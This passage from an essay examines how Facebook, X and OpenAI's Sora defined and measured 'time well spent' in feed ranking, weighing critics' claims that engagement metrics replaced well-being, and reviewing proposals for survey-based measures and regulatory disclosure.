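The weight on resharing was harder to change because it increased engagement more. A part of the formula called "downstream MSI" raised a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Facebook removed this for political and health posts in the spring of 2020, after tests showed that the change reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked to extend the change to other subjects. She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but had said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was supposed to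 be a proxy for well-being, but by then a material drop in it was a reason to reject a change that might have improved people's feeds.

### Dashboards, X and Sora

Apple and Google took up the idea in 2018 by adding dashboards that show people how long they spend on their phones and in each app. The dashboards didn't change how any content was ranked. They can help people who have lost track of their phone use, but they count an hour of video clips someone regrets watching the same as an hour talking to a sister.

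At X, Elon Musk has said the aim is to maximize "unregretted user-seconds". As an objective this is close to what Harris wanted, and a ranking score could include it:

Expected unregretted seconds = predicted viewing time × P(person doesn't regret it)

A 60-second clip with a 50% chance of being regretted would score 30, and a 40-second clip with a 10% chance would score 36. To estimate those chances, X would have to ask a sample of people afterward which clips they regretted watching.

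X hopes its ranking will produce "unregretted" viewing time, but its published code counts viewing time without predicting regret. An extra minute of viewing therefore adds the same amount to a post's score whether or not the person will regret it. X may use regret in a component it hasn't released.

OpenAI made a more testable promise when it launched Sora, an app with a feed of AI-generated videos, in September 2025. Sam Altman wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and it would discontinue the service if it couldn't fix the problem. The company also said it would let users steer the feed with written instructions and would periodically ask them about their well-being.

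Altman's test for Sora sets a question for users, a delay before asking it and a consequence, which few companies do. The question is hard to answer because nobody can observe the six months they would have had without the app. Asking a random group of users to go without Sora and comparing their lives with those of other users would give better evidence. Sora could also pass a test based on "most users" even if a large minority ended up worse off. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app, when even its first users had only just reached six months. A company can close an expensive product for many reasons, so the closure doesn't show that Sora failed the test.

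### Did companies take the slogan without the measure?

Critics of Facebook's change point out that it replaced one kind of engagement with another. Axios (2018) reported that the company was changing its measure of success from "time spent" to engagement such as comments. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* adds that Facebook hadn't published its evaluation of the change and that it relied on earlier research comparing active and passive use of social media. People who comment more may be happier because they have close friends, in which case getting people to comment more wouldn't make them happier.

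Edelman gives a more favorable account in his profile, where he says his survey-based metrics led directly to ranking changes in Facebook's News Feed and Apple's App Store (Edelman). He doesn't identify the changes, and according to the leaked documents that Metz describes, the 2018 weights came from Facebook's own surveys and experiments. The 2019 questions about whether posts were worth people's time fit his claim better.

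Facebook has argued, in part, that its critics expect too much of a formula. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization and that a dedicated team works to limit the damage. The company told Metz that it had tested three versions before launch and that it continually updates the formula based on research and feedback. A spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Meta says in *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021) that it has studied well-being for more than a decade and has introduced nearly ten products since 2018 to help people manage their use.

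The company can also say that it accepted people spending less time on Facebook. That time had already fallen by about 50 million hours a day, or 5%, in the last quarter of 2017, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Spins Decline in Facebook Usage as a Good Thing*. Zuckerberg went ahead even though he expected it to fall further. That was a real departure from maximizing time, though giving up some passive viewing to stop a decline in posting was also a sensible way to protect the business.

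Sophie Alpert, a Facebook engineer who didn't work on the feed, offered a less cynical explanation. In Alpert's (2018) story, a well-meaning team starts by counting likes, comments and time because they seem like reasonable measures. The team then learns that people don't feel their time is well spent and that passive viewing is associated with being less happy, so it looks for a better metric. But because comments are much easier to measure every day than contentment, a team like this could easily end up optimizing comments.

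The criticism is fair for the 2018 launch. Facebook asked people what they found meaningful before it set the weights, but the score counted interactions regardless of whether people were glad to have had them. From 2019 the criticism is only partly right, because Facebook also used predicted survey answers in the ranking, alongside the interaction points.

### Making the measure harder to drop

"Time well spent" was easy for companies to adopt because each could define it in its own way. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes a 2020 workshop whose participants recommended standard survey questions so that platforms could be compared. They also suggested paying a panel of users to answer a question every day. Paid panelists would tire of surveys less quickly than ordinary users, and a platform could track how each person's opinion changed as the feed did. Scoring whole feeds instead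 of single items would also help, because ten stories about one politician can each be worth reading and still make a poor feed.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's 2025 proposals address the gap between what companies promise and what they optimize. They would require platforms to disclose the data and weights behind their rankings and the metrics they use to judge product teams. Platforms would also have to offer a feed designed for long-term value, make it the default for minors, and keep holdout groups for at least a year so that independent auditors could check the results. Under these rules, Facebook would have had to disclose in 2018 that its ranking gave a long comment 30 points, and outsiders could have objected before political parties rewrote their posts to suit that weighting.

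Disclosing the point values helps people game the ranking, since anyone who knows that a five-word comment earns 30 points can ask for five-word comments. But publishers and political parties worked out the incentives without seeing the numbers, so secrecy protected Facebook less than it might seem.

Legal pressure has so far been clearer about what feeds should stop doing than about what they should do instead. The European Commission's request that Meta make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" doesn't specify what should replace engagement. Meta could comply with such a request by giving more weight to predicted survey answers, or by choosing another click count and calling it meaningful. To rule out the click count, a regulator would have to require the company to ask users a set question after they had used the feed, and to publish the answers from people with and without the new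 ranking.
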